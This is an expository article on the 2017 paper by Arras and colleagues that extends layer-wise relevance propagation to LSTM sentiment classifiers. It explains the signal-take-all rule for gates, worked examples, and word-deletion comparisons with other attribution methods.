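# Layer-wise relevance propagation for LSTMs: the 2017 sentiment analysis paper by Leila Arras and colleagues

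## The paper, the sentiment classifier and the problem of explaining it

*Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* is a 2017 paper by Leila Arras, Grégoire Montavon, Klaus-Robert Müller and Wojciech Samek, machine-learning researchers at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and the Technical University in Berlin. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that divides a neural network's output among its inputs, to long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read text one word at a time. The paper adds a single rule for the places where an LSTM multiplies two internal values. The rule gives none of the product's share of the output to the factor that acts as a gate and all of it to the other factor. Arras and her colleagues tested the rule on a classifier of movie-review sentences, where it identified the decisive words better than a gradient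 method.

The paper appeared at the *8th Workshop on Computational Approaches to Subjectivity, Sentiment and Social Media Analysis* (WASSA), which met in Copenhagen on 8 September 2017 alongside EMNLP, a large conference on natural language processing. Arras and colleagues presented it there as a poster. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out that a later extension of LRP to transformers, the networks behind current language models, makes a choice equivalent to the paper's rule.

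### A number for every word

The paper's test data includes the sentence "a worthy entry into a very difficult genre", which human raters judged very positive. A trained network gives the whole sentence a single score for "very positive". That score does not show whether the network relied on *worthy*, or whether *difficult* lowered the score.

The aim is to assign a number to each word. The network gives an input $x$ a score $f_c(x)$ for class $c$. Arras and colleagues look for a relevance $R_d$ for each component $x_d$ of the input, which measures how far that component counted toward or against class $c$. The class under examination is called the target class. Relevance only makes sense relative to it, since a word that counts for "very positive" may well count against "very negative".

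Relevance in this sense describes the network rather than the sentence, so if the network handles a negation wrongly, an accurate explanation will show the error. Arras and colleagues say that their explanations can only be as good as the classifier being explained, and that a more carefully tuned classifier might yield better explanations.

### The treebank and the classifier

The sentences come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, built it from 10,662 review excerpts on Rotten Tomatoes. Their parser split some excerpts, which gave 11,855 sentences, and broke every sentence into its grammatical parts, yielding 215,154 distinct phrases. Three paid annotators rated each phrase on a 25-position slider. They saw the phrases in random order so that the rest of the sentence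 would not influence the rating. Most ratings fell on a few marked positions, so the researchers merged the scale into five classes: very negative, negative, neutral, positive and very positive.

The treebank is useful for studying how words combine because it has ratings at every level, from single words to full sentences. Socher and colleagues found that most short phrases were neutral and that strong sentiment tended to build up in longer ones. Negation does not simply reverse sentiment. Calling a film "not terrible" means that it is less bad than a terrible one, but does not praise it. A method that gave each word a fixed value, as a dictionary of positive and negative words does, would miss these effects.

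Arras and her co-authors used a network that Li, Chen and colleagues had trained on the treebank and released in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015). Li's group discarded the parse trees, treated each labelled phrase as a sequence of words, and trained a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM on these sequences. The 2017 paper uses the bidirectional LSTM. This network represents each word by an embedding, a list of 60 numbers learned in training, and its hidden layer has 60 units in each reading direction.

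Arras and colleagues' network reached an accuracy of 46.3% over five classes on the treebank's 2,210 test sentences, and 82.9% on positive versus negative with the neutral sentences left out. Both figures are below the 48.8% and 87.8% that Li and colleagues had reported for their bidirectional LSTM, and it is unclear why. The gap matters little for comparing explanation methods, since every method explains the same trained network. It matters more that the network gets over half of the test sentences wrong on the five-class task, which leaves plenty of mistakes to explain as well as successes. Their code repository, *LRP for LSTM*, includes the trained network and the test sentences, so anyone can rerun the explanations.

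The classifier is typical of its time. In *The Association of Transformer-based Sentiment Analysis with Symptom Distress and Deterioration* (2026), Faust, Awad and colleagues report that an LSTM from 2015 scored 46.4% on five classes and 84.9% on two. BERT-large, a transformer that other researchers fine-tuned on the treebank in 2019, reached 55.5% and 93.1%, and gains since then have been moderate. General-purpose chat models can now do the two-class task from a written instruction. In *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), versions of GPT and Gemini mostly scored between 85% and 95%, depending on the prompt.

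### Inside the LSTM

A recurrent network carries a state from one word to the next. An LSTM carries two: a memory cell $c_t$ and a hidden state $h_t$, where $t$ counts the words read so far. For the word with embedding $x_t$, the network in the 2017 paper computes

$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \mathrm{sigm}(W_i h_{t-1} + U_i x_t + b_i)\\
f_t &= \mathrm{sigm}(W_f h_{t-1} + U_f x_t + b_f)\\
o_t &= \mathrm{sigm}(W_o h_{t-1} + U_o x_t + b_o)\\
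g_t &= \tanh(W_g h_{t-1} + U_g x_t + b_g)\\
c_t &= i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the biases $b$ are fixed after training, and both states start at zero. The sign $\odot$ means that two vectors are multiplied entry by entry. The function sigm maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh to a value between −1 and 1.

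The first three lines compute the gates. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much new content enters the memory cell. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old content stays. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell's content passes into the hidden state, which the network uses to process the next word and, at the end, to classify the text. The new content is $g_t$, which is not a gate despite the letter g.

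Suppose, for example, that the cell of a single unit holds 0.5, the forget gate is at 0.9, the new content is −0.8 and the input gate is at 0.2. The cell's new value is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0.29. With the output gate at 0.5, the hidden state becomes 0.5 × tanh(0.29), or about 0.14. The new word was strongly negative for this unit, but the input gate let only a fifth of it through. If the forget gate stayed at 0.9, about a third of the cell's current content would remain ten words later.

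The equations contain three products: $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$, $i_t \odot g_t$ and $o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$. Each multiplies a gate by a signal, the value that the gate scales (called the "source" in the 2017 paper). A gate can shrink its signal nearly to zero but cannot reverse its sign. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced the architecture, with its multiplicative gates, in *Long Short-Term Memory* (1997); Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added the forget gate in 2000. Earlier versions of LRP had no rule for these products. In a sentence of 20 words, the classifier performs 3 × 60 × 20 = 3,600 such multiplications in each reading direction.

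The bidirectional classifier uses two separate LSTMs, one reading the sentence from left to right and the other from right to left. The network joins their last hidden states into one vector of 120 numbers, and a final linear layer turns that vector into five scores, one per class. The explanation starts from these scores, written $f_c(x)$, which are not probabilities and can be negative.

### Sensitivity analysis

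Li and colleagues had already tried to find out which words their networks relied on. They took the derivative of the class score with respect to every number in every embedding and plotted its absolute size. The 2017 paper uses a close relative of this as its baseline, under the name sensitivity analysis, with the square in place of the absolute value:

$$R_d = \left(\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_d}(x)\right)^2$$

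The derivative measures how fast the score changes with small changes in $x_d$. It takes little computation to obtain, because backpropagation, the standard procedure for training networks, computes such derivatives anyway.

A square is never negative, so sensitivity analysis cannot mark anything as counting against the target class. Adding up the relevances of all inputs gives

$$\sum_d R_d = \|\nabla_x f_c(x)\|_2^2,$$

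the squared norm of the gradient. That total describes how steep the score is around this sentence, which is a different matter from how high it is.

The score $f = 2x_1 - 3x_2$ equals 7 at the point $x_1 = 5$, $x_2 = 1$, where the first input raises it by 10 and the second lowers it by 3. Sensitivity analysis assigns 4 to the first input and 9 to the second, a total of 13. It ranks the second input higher, does not show that this input lowered the score, and would return the same two numbers at any other point.

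Li's group had seen derivatives fail to explain a real network's prediction. Their simple recurrent network correctly classified the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as "very negative", yet the derivatives were large only for the second, positive clause. The prediction evidently depended on *hate*, but the derivatives did not show it. Li and colleagues considered this a limitation of their method, because a first derivative is only a rough guide to what each word contributes when the score is a highly non-linear function.

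Any method of this kind returns 60 relevances per word, one for each dimension of the embedding, and the single dimensions have no meaning that a reader could use. Li's group had left them separate. Arras and colleagues add them up:

$$R(\text{word } t) = \sum_{i=1}^{60} R_{t,i}$$

In sensitivity analysis, a word's relevance is the squared norm of the gradient with respect to its embedding, so it is never negative. In LRP, the dimensions of the embedding can have positive or negative relevance, which can cancel when summed. A word with a relevance near zero may therefore have had no influence, or positive and negative influences that balanced.

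### Layer-wise relevance propagation before 2017

LRP divides the score itself among the classifier's inputs. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) devised it for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They wanted to write the score as a sum of terms, one per pixel, positive for evidence in favour of the class and negative for evidence against it. To compute these terms, LRP starts with the score at the output and works backwards through the network. Each neuron passes the relevance it has received to the neurons that fed it, until all the relevance has reached the input.

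The condition that holds the procedure together is conservation. No relevance may appear or vanish between one layer and the next, so that

$$f_c(x) = \dots = \sum_{\text{upper layer}} R = \sum_{\text{lower layer}} R = \dots = \sum_d R_d.$$

In practice the sums match only approximately, because the network's bias terms and a small constant that prevents division by zero can absorb some relevance. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues compare the principle to Kirchhoff's first law, under which the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out. Because of this principle, one can read a word's relevance as its share of the score.

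Conservation alone does not determine what the shares should be. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints, which different algorithms can satisfy with different results. Their example of a bad algorithm divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. In the small example above, that would give about 5.4 to the first input and 1.6 to the second. These add up to 7, but the second input appears to support a score that it lowered. Dividing the score in proportion to the signed contributions gives 10 and −3, which also add up to 7 and have the correct signs.

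Arras and colleagues noted in 2025 that methods that divide the score, such as LRP, have to simplify the network, for example by treating some of its computed values as constants. Gradients need no such assumptions, but they explain the slope of the score rather than the score itself.

Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) brought the method to text in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*. They applied it to a convolutional network that slid filters along the text two words at a time. The network sorted newsgroup posts into twenty topics with an accuracy of about 80%. In a post about space flight, LRP gave the word *ride* strongly negative relevance whenever the target class was something other than motorcycles, while sensitivity analysis gave it a mildly positive value. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) also used LRP on a convolutional network and on a support vector machine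 that ignores word order, in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*.

The convolutional network posed no new difficulty for LRP. Its layers either compute weighted sums or pick the largest of several values. A weighted sum is already divided into terms, and where the network picks a maximum, the authors gave all the relevance to the value it picked. They named recurrent networks as future work. In an LSTM, the main difficulty is that gates multiply signals. The recurrence is easier to handle, because one can unroll the network into a long chain with one link per word and go back along it as through any other network. But when a gate of 0.2 scales a signal of −0.8 down to −0.16, the −0.16 can't be split into a part from the gate and a part from the signal in the way that 10 and −3 belong to the two inputs of a sum. Conservation doesn't help to choose a split, because the shares add up correctly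 whether the gate gets all of the relevance, half of it or none.

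## How relevance travels backward through an LSTM

### From the class score to the hidden states

The backward pass starts once the network has read the sentence and computed its five scores. Arras and colleagues assign the output neuron of the target class a relevance equal to its score, $f_c(x)$, and ignore the other four output neurons.

Two kinds of connection lie between that neuron and the words: weighted sums and products. In a weighted sum, neuron $j$ has the value $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$, where the $z_i$ are the values of the neurons below it. If neuron $j$ has relevance $R_j$, the part that goes to neuron $i$ is

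$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_i w_{ij} + \dfrac{\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j) + \delta\, b_j}{N}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\; R_j ,$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons that feed neuron $j$. A lower neuron usually feeds many upper ones, and its relevance $R_i$ is the sum of what it gets from all of them.

Without the terms in $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, the fraction is $z_i w_{ij} / z_j$, the signed share of the sum that came from neuron $i$. The stabilizer $\epsilon$, which Arras and colleagues set to 0.001, keeps the denominator away from zero, but shares can still be large when contributions nearly cancel. If two neurons contribute 1 and −0.99, the rule multiplies $R_j$ by about 91 for the first and about −90 for the second. The 2017 formula also adds the stabilizer to the numerator, divided evenly among the $N$ neurons, so that no relevance is lost. The simpler version that Arras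 and colleagues used in 2019 has $\epsilon$ only in the denominator, where it absorbs a little relevance.

The factor $\delta$ determines what happens to the bias's share of the relevance. By default $\delta$ is 0, and that share is not passed to the neurons below. If $z_j$ is 2 and the bias contributed 0.5 of that, the neurons below receive only three quarters of $R_j$. Setting $\delta$ to 1 divides the bias's share evenly among those neurons, which conserves total relevance from layer to layer. The even split is arbitrary, since the bias does not depend on any of them.

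An activation function such as tanh has one input and one output, so the relevance passes through unchanged. Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, compares this to a person with two part-time jobs. Her income tax is a non-linear function of her total pay, but she can still split her take-home pay between the jobs in proportion to what each paid before tax.

These rules distribute the target class's score over the final hidden states of the two LSTMs. The backward pass then continues through each LSTM separately, and a word's total relevance is the sum of the relevance it receives from the two.

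### The rule for gates

The next step back is the first product, $h_T = o_T \odot \tanh(c_T)$, where $T$ is the last word the LSTM read. For any product $z_j = z_g \cdot z_s$ of a gate $z_g$ and a signal $z_s$, Arras and colleagues propose

$$R_g = 0, \qquad R_s = R_j .$$

Later papers call this the signal-take-all rule, or LRP-all. The rule appears to ignore the gate, but Arras and colleagues argue that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass. Its value determined how large the product was when it entered the next sum, and LRP divides relevance among the terms of that sum according to their size. If the gate is nearly closed, the product therefore receives little relevance to pass on. Arras and colleagues added in 2019 that the rule fits Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's original purpose for gates, which was that gates would control the flow of information without being information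 themselves.

The relevance of $h_T$ passes to $\tanh(c_T)$ and then, unchanged, to the memory cell $c_T$. The cell is the sum of new content, $i_T \odot g_T$, and retained content, $f_T \odot c_{T-1}$, so its relevance divides in proportion to these two terms. The product rule assigns the new content's share to $g_T$ and the retained content's share to the earlier cell $c_{T-1}$. Since $g_T$ is the tanh of a weighted sum over the current word and the previous hidden state, its relevance divides between those two.

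Hao sets out this derivation step by step and points out that an earlier cell collects relevance by two routes. Some comes straight from the later cell, and some comes through the hidden state that the network used when it read the next word. With the stabilizer left out and division taken entry by entry,

$$
\begin{aligned}
R(g_t) &= \frac{i_t \odot g_t}{c_t} \odot R(c_t)\\
R(c_{t-1}) &= \frac{f_t \odot c_{t-1}}{c_t} \odot R(c_t) + R(h_{t-1})
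\end{aligned}
$$

The procedure repeats until it reaches the first word. It uses only two of the LSTM's eight weight matrices, $W_g$ and $U_g$. The other six compute the gates, so a word can receive relevance for the content it contributes but not for its effect on the gates.

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) note in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* that LRP takes one forward and one backward pass. Occlusion, which blanks each word in turn and records the change in the output, needs a forward pass for every word. They also correct a claim in the literature that LRP is equivalent to Gradient×Input, which multiplies each input by the derivative of the score. The two agree when the stabilizer is zero and the network's only non-linear parts are rectified linear units (ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero) and max pooling. They differ in an LSTM, partly because derivatives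 also flow back through the gates, while the signal-take-all rule sends no relevance there.

### A worked example

The example below uses invented numbers, one memory cell and two words. Its gates and signals depend only on the current word, it has no biases, and the stabilizer is zero.

At the first word, the input gate is 0.9 and the signal is 0.8, so the cell holds 0.72. At the second word, the forget gate is 0.5, which reduces the old content to 0.36. The input gate is 0.6 and the signal is −0.1, so the new input adds −0.06 and the cell holds 0.30. With an output gate of 0.8 and an output weight of 10, the score is 10 × 0.8 × tanh(0.30), or about 2.33.

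All 2.33 of the relevance passes back to the cell, where it splits in proportion to the two words' contributions, 0.36 and −0.06. The first word gets 0.36/0.30 × 2.33, or about +2.80, and the second gets −0.06/0.30 × 2.33, or about −0.47.

If the forget gate had been 0.9, the final cell value would have been 0.588 and the score about 4.23. The relevances would then be about +4.66 for the first word and −0.43 for the second. The forget gate receives no relevance in either case, but the change in its value changes the first word's relevance by almost 1.9.

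The example also shows that the rule gives a word no relevance for its effect on the forget gate. The forget gate at the second word depends on that word, so the second word held the score down to 2.33 by erasing half of what the first had stored. Under the rule, this loss lowers the first word's relevance. The second word's relevance hardly changes, because it covers only the −0.06 that this word added to the cell.

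### Other ways to divide a product

Other researchers assign some of the relevance to the gate. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017) applied LRP to a Chinese–English translation network using the proportional rule, which gives each factor of a product a share of the relevance equal to its value divided by the sum of the factors. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, arrived at the same rule independently in reinforcement learning, where they wanted to trace a reward at the end of a game back to the moves that earned it. They also listed the half rule, which splits the relevance equally, as an alternative. Arras and colleagues added an absolute-value rule to their 2019 comparison.

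All four rules conserve relevance, but they give different answers for the two words in the illustration:

| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | $0$ | $R_j$ | +2.80 | −0.47 |
| Proportional | $\frac{z_g}{z_g+z_s}R_j$ | $\frac{z_s}{z_g+z_s}R_j$ | +0.44 | +1.89 |
| Absolute-value | $\frac{\lvert z_g\rvert}{\lvert z_g\rvert+\lvert z_s\rvert}R_j$ | $\frac{\lvert z_s\rvert}{\lvert z_g\rvert+\lvert z_s\rvert}R_j$ | +0.44 | +1.89 |
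| Half | $\frac{1}{2}R_j$ | $\frac{1}{2}R_j$ | +0.70 | +1.63 |

Relevance assigned to a gate passes back to the inputs the network computed the gate from, which here means the current word. The output gate and the forget gate were both computed from the second word, so the rival rules make that word the main support for the score. This is partly defensible, since the second word did open the output gate to 0.8. The credit for the forget gate is harder to defend. That gate lowered the score by removing half of the first word's content, but the half rule gives the second word +0.70 for it, because rules of this kind credit a gate for what it let through even if its main effect was to hold something back.

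The proportional rule has another weakness when the signal is negative. At the second word, the gate is 0.6 and the signal is −0.1, so the shares are 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and −0.1/0.5 = −0.2, and the signal's relevance has the opposite sign to the product's. The table doesn't show the separate shares because both end up at the same word. If the signal had been −0.59, the shares would have been 60 and −59. Using absolute values prevents such large shares. In their 2019 tests, Arras and colleagues had to raise the stabilizer for the proportional rule from 0.001 to 0.2. They tried seven values, and 0.2 was the lowest that kept the computation stable.

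### The justification by Taylor expansion

Arras and colleagues justify their rule by intuition alone. A more formal argument uses a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function around a reference point. To get each input's first-order term, one multiplies the input's difference from its reference value by the function's slope for that input at the reference point. If the function is zero at the reference point and the higher-order terms are small, the first-order terms add up to roughly the function's value, so one can read each term as its input's share of that value.

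Samek, Arras and colleagues write in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that a Taylor expansion does not work for a deep network as a whole, because the network is too far from linear and has too many possible reference points. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one layer at a time. It expresses a neuron's relevance as a function of the values just below it and expands that simpler function.

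For a product, the split of relevance between the two factors depends on the reference point. Arjona-Medina and colleagues assume that both factors are positive and expand $x_1 x_2$ around a point $(a, a)$, which gives the first-order terms $a(x_1 - a)$ and $a(x_2 - a)$. They divide each term by the sum of the two and let $a$ go to zero. This gives the proportional rule, with shares $x_1/(x_1+x_2)$ and $x_2/(x_1+x_2)$. In practice, they first rescale both factors to between 0 and 1.

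This derivation has two weaknesses. As $a$ goes to zero, both first-order terms also go to zero and only their ratio remains, so the whole value of the product is in the second-order term, which the method discards. Samek and colleagues themselves use the product of two numbers near zero as an example of a function that a Taylor expansion cannot usefully divide, because the factors matter only jointly. The derivation also assumes positive factors, but tanh makes many signals in a standard LSTM negative.

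Arras and colleagues chose a different reference point in 2019. Let $u_g$ and $u_s$ be the weighted sums that enter the gate's sigmoid and the signal's tanh. They model the relevance of the product as

$$\hat{R}(u_g, u_s) = \mathrm{sigm}(u_g)\,\tanh(u_s)\,c ,$$

where the constant $c$ makes the model match the actual relevance at the current input. Treating $c$ as constant nearby is an approximation. The sigmoid never reaches zero, so the model is zero only where $u_s = 0$, and the nearest such point is $(u_g, 0)$. The first-order terms there are

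$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{gate:}\quad & \mathrm{sigm}'(u_g)\,\tanh(0)\,c\,(u_g - u_g) = 0\\
\text{signal:}\quad & \mathrm{sigm}(u_g)\,\tanh'(0)\,c\,(u_s - 0) = \mathrm{sigm}(u_g)\,u_s\,c
\end{aligned}
$$

The gate's term vanishes and only the signal's term remains, as in the signal-take-all rule. If the signal were linear, or came from a ReLU, its term would equal the product's relevance exactly. With tanh the two differ, because the term contains $u_s$ where the model has $\tanh(u_s)$. At $u_s = 0.1$ the gap is below one percent, but at $u_s = 2$ the term is more than twice the product's relevance. The signal-take-all rule avoids this mismatch by giving the signal the product's actual relevance, which preserves the total.

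The argument depends on the fact that tanh passes through zero and the sigmoid does not. If the signal also came from a sigmoid, it would be 0.5 when $u_s = 0$, and the product would no longer be zero. Arras and colleagues accept that such a network needs a different rule. The argument also does not address what a trained network has learned to use its gates for.

### How relevance fades with distance

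A word's content passes through one forget gate for every later word. Arras and colleagues worked out the effect on relevance for a simplified LSTM in which signals depend only on the current word. For a single cell, the word at position $t$ gets

$$R_t = \left(\prod_{\tau=t+1}^{T} f_\tau\right) i_t\, g_t\; \frac{R(c_T)}{c_T} .$$

The last factor is the same for every word. The middle factor, $i_t g_t$, is what the word added to the cell, and it can be positive or negative. The product of forget gates shrinks exponentially unless the gates stay close to 1. If every forget gate is 0.5, a word ten places before the last keeps about 0.1% of the relevance it would have had as the last word.

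This fading accurately reflects the network, because the same product scales the word's content in the forward pass. In the sentiment classifier, the signals also depend on the previous hidden state, which gives relevance a second path to earlier words. The classifier's two LSTMs read in opposite directions, so the words that one reads first are the last ones the other reads.

### The moneybag experiment

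Arras and colleagues nevertheless regarded the fading as a problem for tasks in which an early event decides a late outcome, and they looked for LSTMs that would be easier to explain. One of their designs has no forget gate and no output gate:

$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \mathrm{sigm}(W_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
g_t &= a\,\mathrm{sigm}(U_g x_t + b_g)\\
c_t &= i_t \odot g_t + c_{t-1}\\
h_t &= a' \tanh(c_t)
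\end{aligned}
$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are fixed scaling factors. Nothing that enters the cell can later fade or be hidden, and contributions cannot cancel because the signal is always positive. New input reaches the cell only through the signal, and the input gate depends only on the previous hidden state.

The researchers tested this modified LSTM on a small game in which an agent moves left or right along a one-dimensional grid and can pick up a moneybag and coins. Coins count only if the agent already has the moneybag, and the whole reward comes at the end. The network received each game as a sequence of steps with four yes-or-no features: whether the agent collected the moneybag, collected a coin, moved left, or moved right. It learned to predict the final reward, and the researchers then used LRP to divide this prediction among the steps.

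The signal-take-all rule gave relevance to the coins and none to the moneybag, although the coins would have been worth nothing without it. The network stored the fact that the agent had the moneybag and used it to open the input gate of a cell that counted coins. The moneybag therefore affected the prediction through a gate, and the rule sends no relevance through gates. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn in *RUDDER* that using gates without giving them relevance "may lead to inconsistencies".

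The proportional and half rules both assigned relevance to the moneybag and to the moves that led to it. In a game where the agent picked up coins but never the moneybag, the coins correctly got no relevance. Arras and colleagues illustrate these results with individual games and do not measure how often each rule succeeds. The modified network also makes the task easier for the rival rules. Its signals are positive, which removes the proportional rule's problem with signs, and they come from a sigmoid, so the Taylor argument for giving the gate no relevance does not apply. A standard LSTM has more connections, and the same information could reach its output through signals as well as gates.

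Sending relevance through the gates made conservation slightly less exact, because some of the relevance stayed in the LSTM. This happened mainly at the input gate of the first step, where there is no earlier event to receive it.

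## What the tests on LSTMs found

### Heatmaps of single sentences

Arras and colleagues first compared LRP with sensitivity analysis on 21 test sentences that raters had judged very negative or very positive. They used the true class as the target class and coloured each word by its relevance, red for positive and blue for negative.

One of the very negative sentences reads "it's neither as romantic nor as thrilling as it should be". Sensitivity analysis gave *thrilling* a fairly high relevance but did not show that the word counts against the class. LRP gave both *romantic* and *thrilling* negative relevance. In the sentence about a worthy entry into a very difficult genre, LRP gave *worthy* positive relevance and *difficult* negative relevance, while sensitivity analysis simply highlighted *difficult*.

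The sign of the relevance LRP assigned to a negation depended on the words that followed. When the target class was "very negative", LRP assigned negative relevance to the *n't* in "don't waste your money" and to *not* before *horrible*, but positive relevance to the same negations before *worth*, *surprises*, *funny* or *good*. Sensitivity analysis cannot show such a change because its scores are unsigned.

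In 2019, Arras and colleagues checked this pattern on short phrases that they assembled from words the classifier handled clearly. In 213 pairs of a negation and a positive word, all classified as negative, the negation had an average relevance of 2.5 and the positive word −1.4. In 347 pairs of an intensifier and a positive word, the intensifier averaged 1.1 and the positive word 4.5, so the intensifier supported the prediction less than the word it strengthened. These averages cover only phrases in which the classifier had responded to the negation or intensifier. It usually did not respond to the negation of a negative word, classifying only 1% of such pairs as neutral and the rest as negative or very negative.

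The heatmaps also helped to explain mistakes. The classifier labelled "it never fails to engage us" negative, although raters had found it very positive. With the true class as target, LRP gave *fails* strongly negative relevance. Arras and colleagues later tried variants of the sentence and found that the classifier did take *never* into account in "never engages us". They suspect that the strong sentiment of *fails* outweighed *never* in the full sentence. The classifier also labelled a very negative review, which crosses a film off the reader's "must-see list", very positive. It handled the negation in "neither a must-see film" but still labelled "never a must-see film" very positive.

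### The most and least relevant words

Arras and colleagues then computed relevances for all 2,210 test sentences with "very positive" as the target class, and ranked every word in them.

| Method | Ten most relevant words | Ten least relevant words |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | broken-down, wall, execution, lackadaisical, milestone, unreality, soldier, mournfully, insight, disorienting | into, what, that, a, do, of, all, ca, in, 's |
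| LRP | funnier, charm, polished, gorgeous, excellent, screen, honest, wall, confidence, perfectly | wrong, n't, forgettable, shame, little, predictable, overblown, trying, lacking, nonsense |

Most of the words LRP ranked highest express praise, and most of those it ranked lowest express criticism, although *wall* and *screen* express neither. Sensitivity analysis ranked rare and vivid words highest, including several negative ones, and function words lowest. Its lowest values therefore mark words that hardly matter, rather than words that count against the class, as LRP's do.

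A list that makes sense to a reader may still misdescribe the network. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) warn against judging explanations by human expectations, because networks often rely on cues that people would ignore. They trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then deleted the questions. The model kept its original answer in 64% of cases. An accurate explanation of those answers would give the question little weight, which most readers would take for an error. An odd-looking explanation of the sentiment classifier may likewise be accurate.

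### The word deletion test

Arras and colleagues measured accuracy without human judgement by deleting words and recording how the classifier's predictions changed. They used the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words and deleted up to five words in each by setting their embeddings to zero. They computed the relevances once, on the complete sentence, with the true class as target.

The researchers tested correctly and incorrectly classified sentences separately. In the correctly classified sentences, they deleted the most relevant words first. If the relevances are accurate, this removes the support for the true class and accuracy falls quickly. In the misclassified sentences, they deleted the least relevant words first, which should remove the evidence against the true class and make the classifier's prediction correct. As a control, they deleted words at random and averaged the results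 of ten runs.

LRP had the largest effect in both tests. On the misclassified sentences, sensitivity analysis did worse than deleting words at random, because it removed function words and left the misleading words in place. The LRP variant that passes the bias's share of relevance to the neurons below did slightly worse than the default, so conserving relevance exactly brought no benefit here.

To see where in a sentence relevance falls, the researchers divided each of the 1,104 sentences with at least 19 words into ten equal parts and added up the absolute LRP relevance in each. Most of it fell in the second half of the sentence, except when the target class was "neutral", where it was concentrated almost equally at the two ends. Arras and colleagues suggest that this is because reviewers often introduce a film first and judge it at the end. Fading at the forget gates could not produce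 this imbalance by itself, because in a bidirectional classifier it would leave more relevance at both ends.

The 2017 paper compared LRP with a weak baseline, a method whose relevance scores have no sign. Half of the deletion test depends on finding words that count against a class, which unsigned scores cannot identify. The result shows that signed relevance is useful, but it gives little reason to prefer LRP to other signed methods, or the signal-take-all rule to other ways of dividing relevance between the factors of a product.

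### The 2019 comparison

Arras and colleagues filled this gap in 2019 by running more methods on the same classifier and the same 1,849 sentences. The methods included Gradient×Input, all four product rules, and two versions of occlusion, one recording the change in the target class's score and the other the change in its probability. The last method was contextual decomposition, which James Murdoch, Peter Liu and Bin Yu had introduced for LSTMs in 2018. This method splits the final hidden state into a part due to a chosen word or phrase and a part due to everything else.

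This time the researchers removed one, two or three words per sentence and joined up what remained. Setting the embeddings to zero gave similar results. They put each method on a scale where random deletion scores 0 and probability-based occlusion scores 100:

$$
\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta_{\text{method}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}{\Delta_{\text{occlusion}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}
$$

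Here $\Delta$ is the average change in accuracy when words are removed. A negative score means that a method did worse than chance.

| Method | Most relevant words removed, correct sentences | Least relevant words removed, misclassified sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (probability) | 100 | 100 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion (score) | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
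| Gradient×Input | 66 | 31 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 35 | −18 |
| LRP, proportional | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, absolute-value | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, half | −3 | 3 |

The standard deviations in the first column reach almost 16 points, so the differences between 92, 96 and 97 mean little. The gap between the product rules, which set how LRP treats gates, is far larger. With the same network and the same treatment of weighted sums, LRP was close to the best method under the signal-take-all rule and close to chance under the half rule.

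In the second column, signal-take-all scored only half as high as probability-based occlusion. Much of that gap probably arises because the two methods explain different quantities. LRP explains only the target class's score, whereas a class's probability and the classifier's final choice both depend on all five scores. When the researchers measured occlusion by the target class's score instead, its result fell from 100 to 50, level with LRP.

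### Objections to deleting words

Deleting words can leave sentences unlike anything the classifier saw in training, so a prediction may change because the deleted word mattered or because the remaining text is strange. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) object that the broken syntax may produce artefacts. Arras and colleagues concede in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* that their shortened sentences may be partly ungrammatical. Random deletion controls for some of this because it also damages the sentences, but it removes many function words and may damage them differently.

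Researchers have not found a remedy without drawbacks. One option is to retrain the network on texts with words removed, so that gaps are no longer unusual inputs. But *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) points out that the results then no longer apply to the network in use. A gentler test blanks each word at random, with a probability that depends on its relevance. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this test favours some methods merely because their higher average scores keep more words in the text. They rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected number of words.

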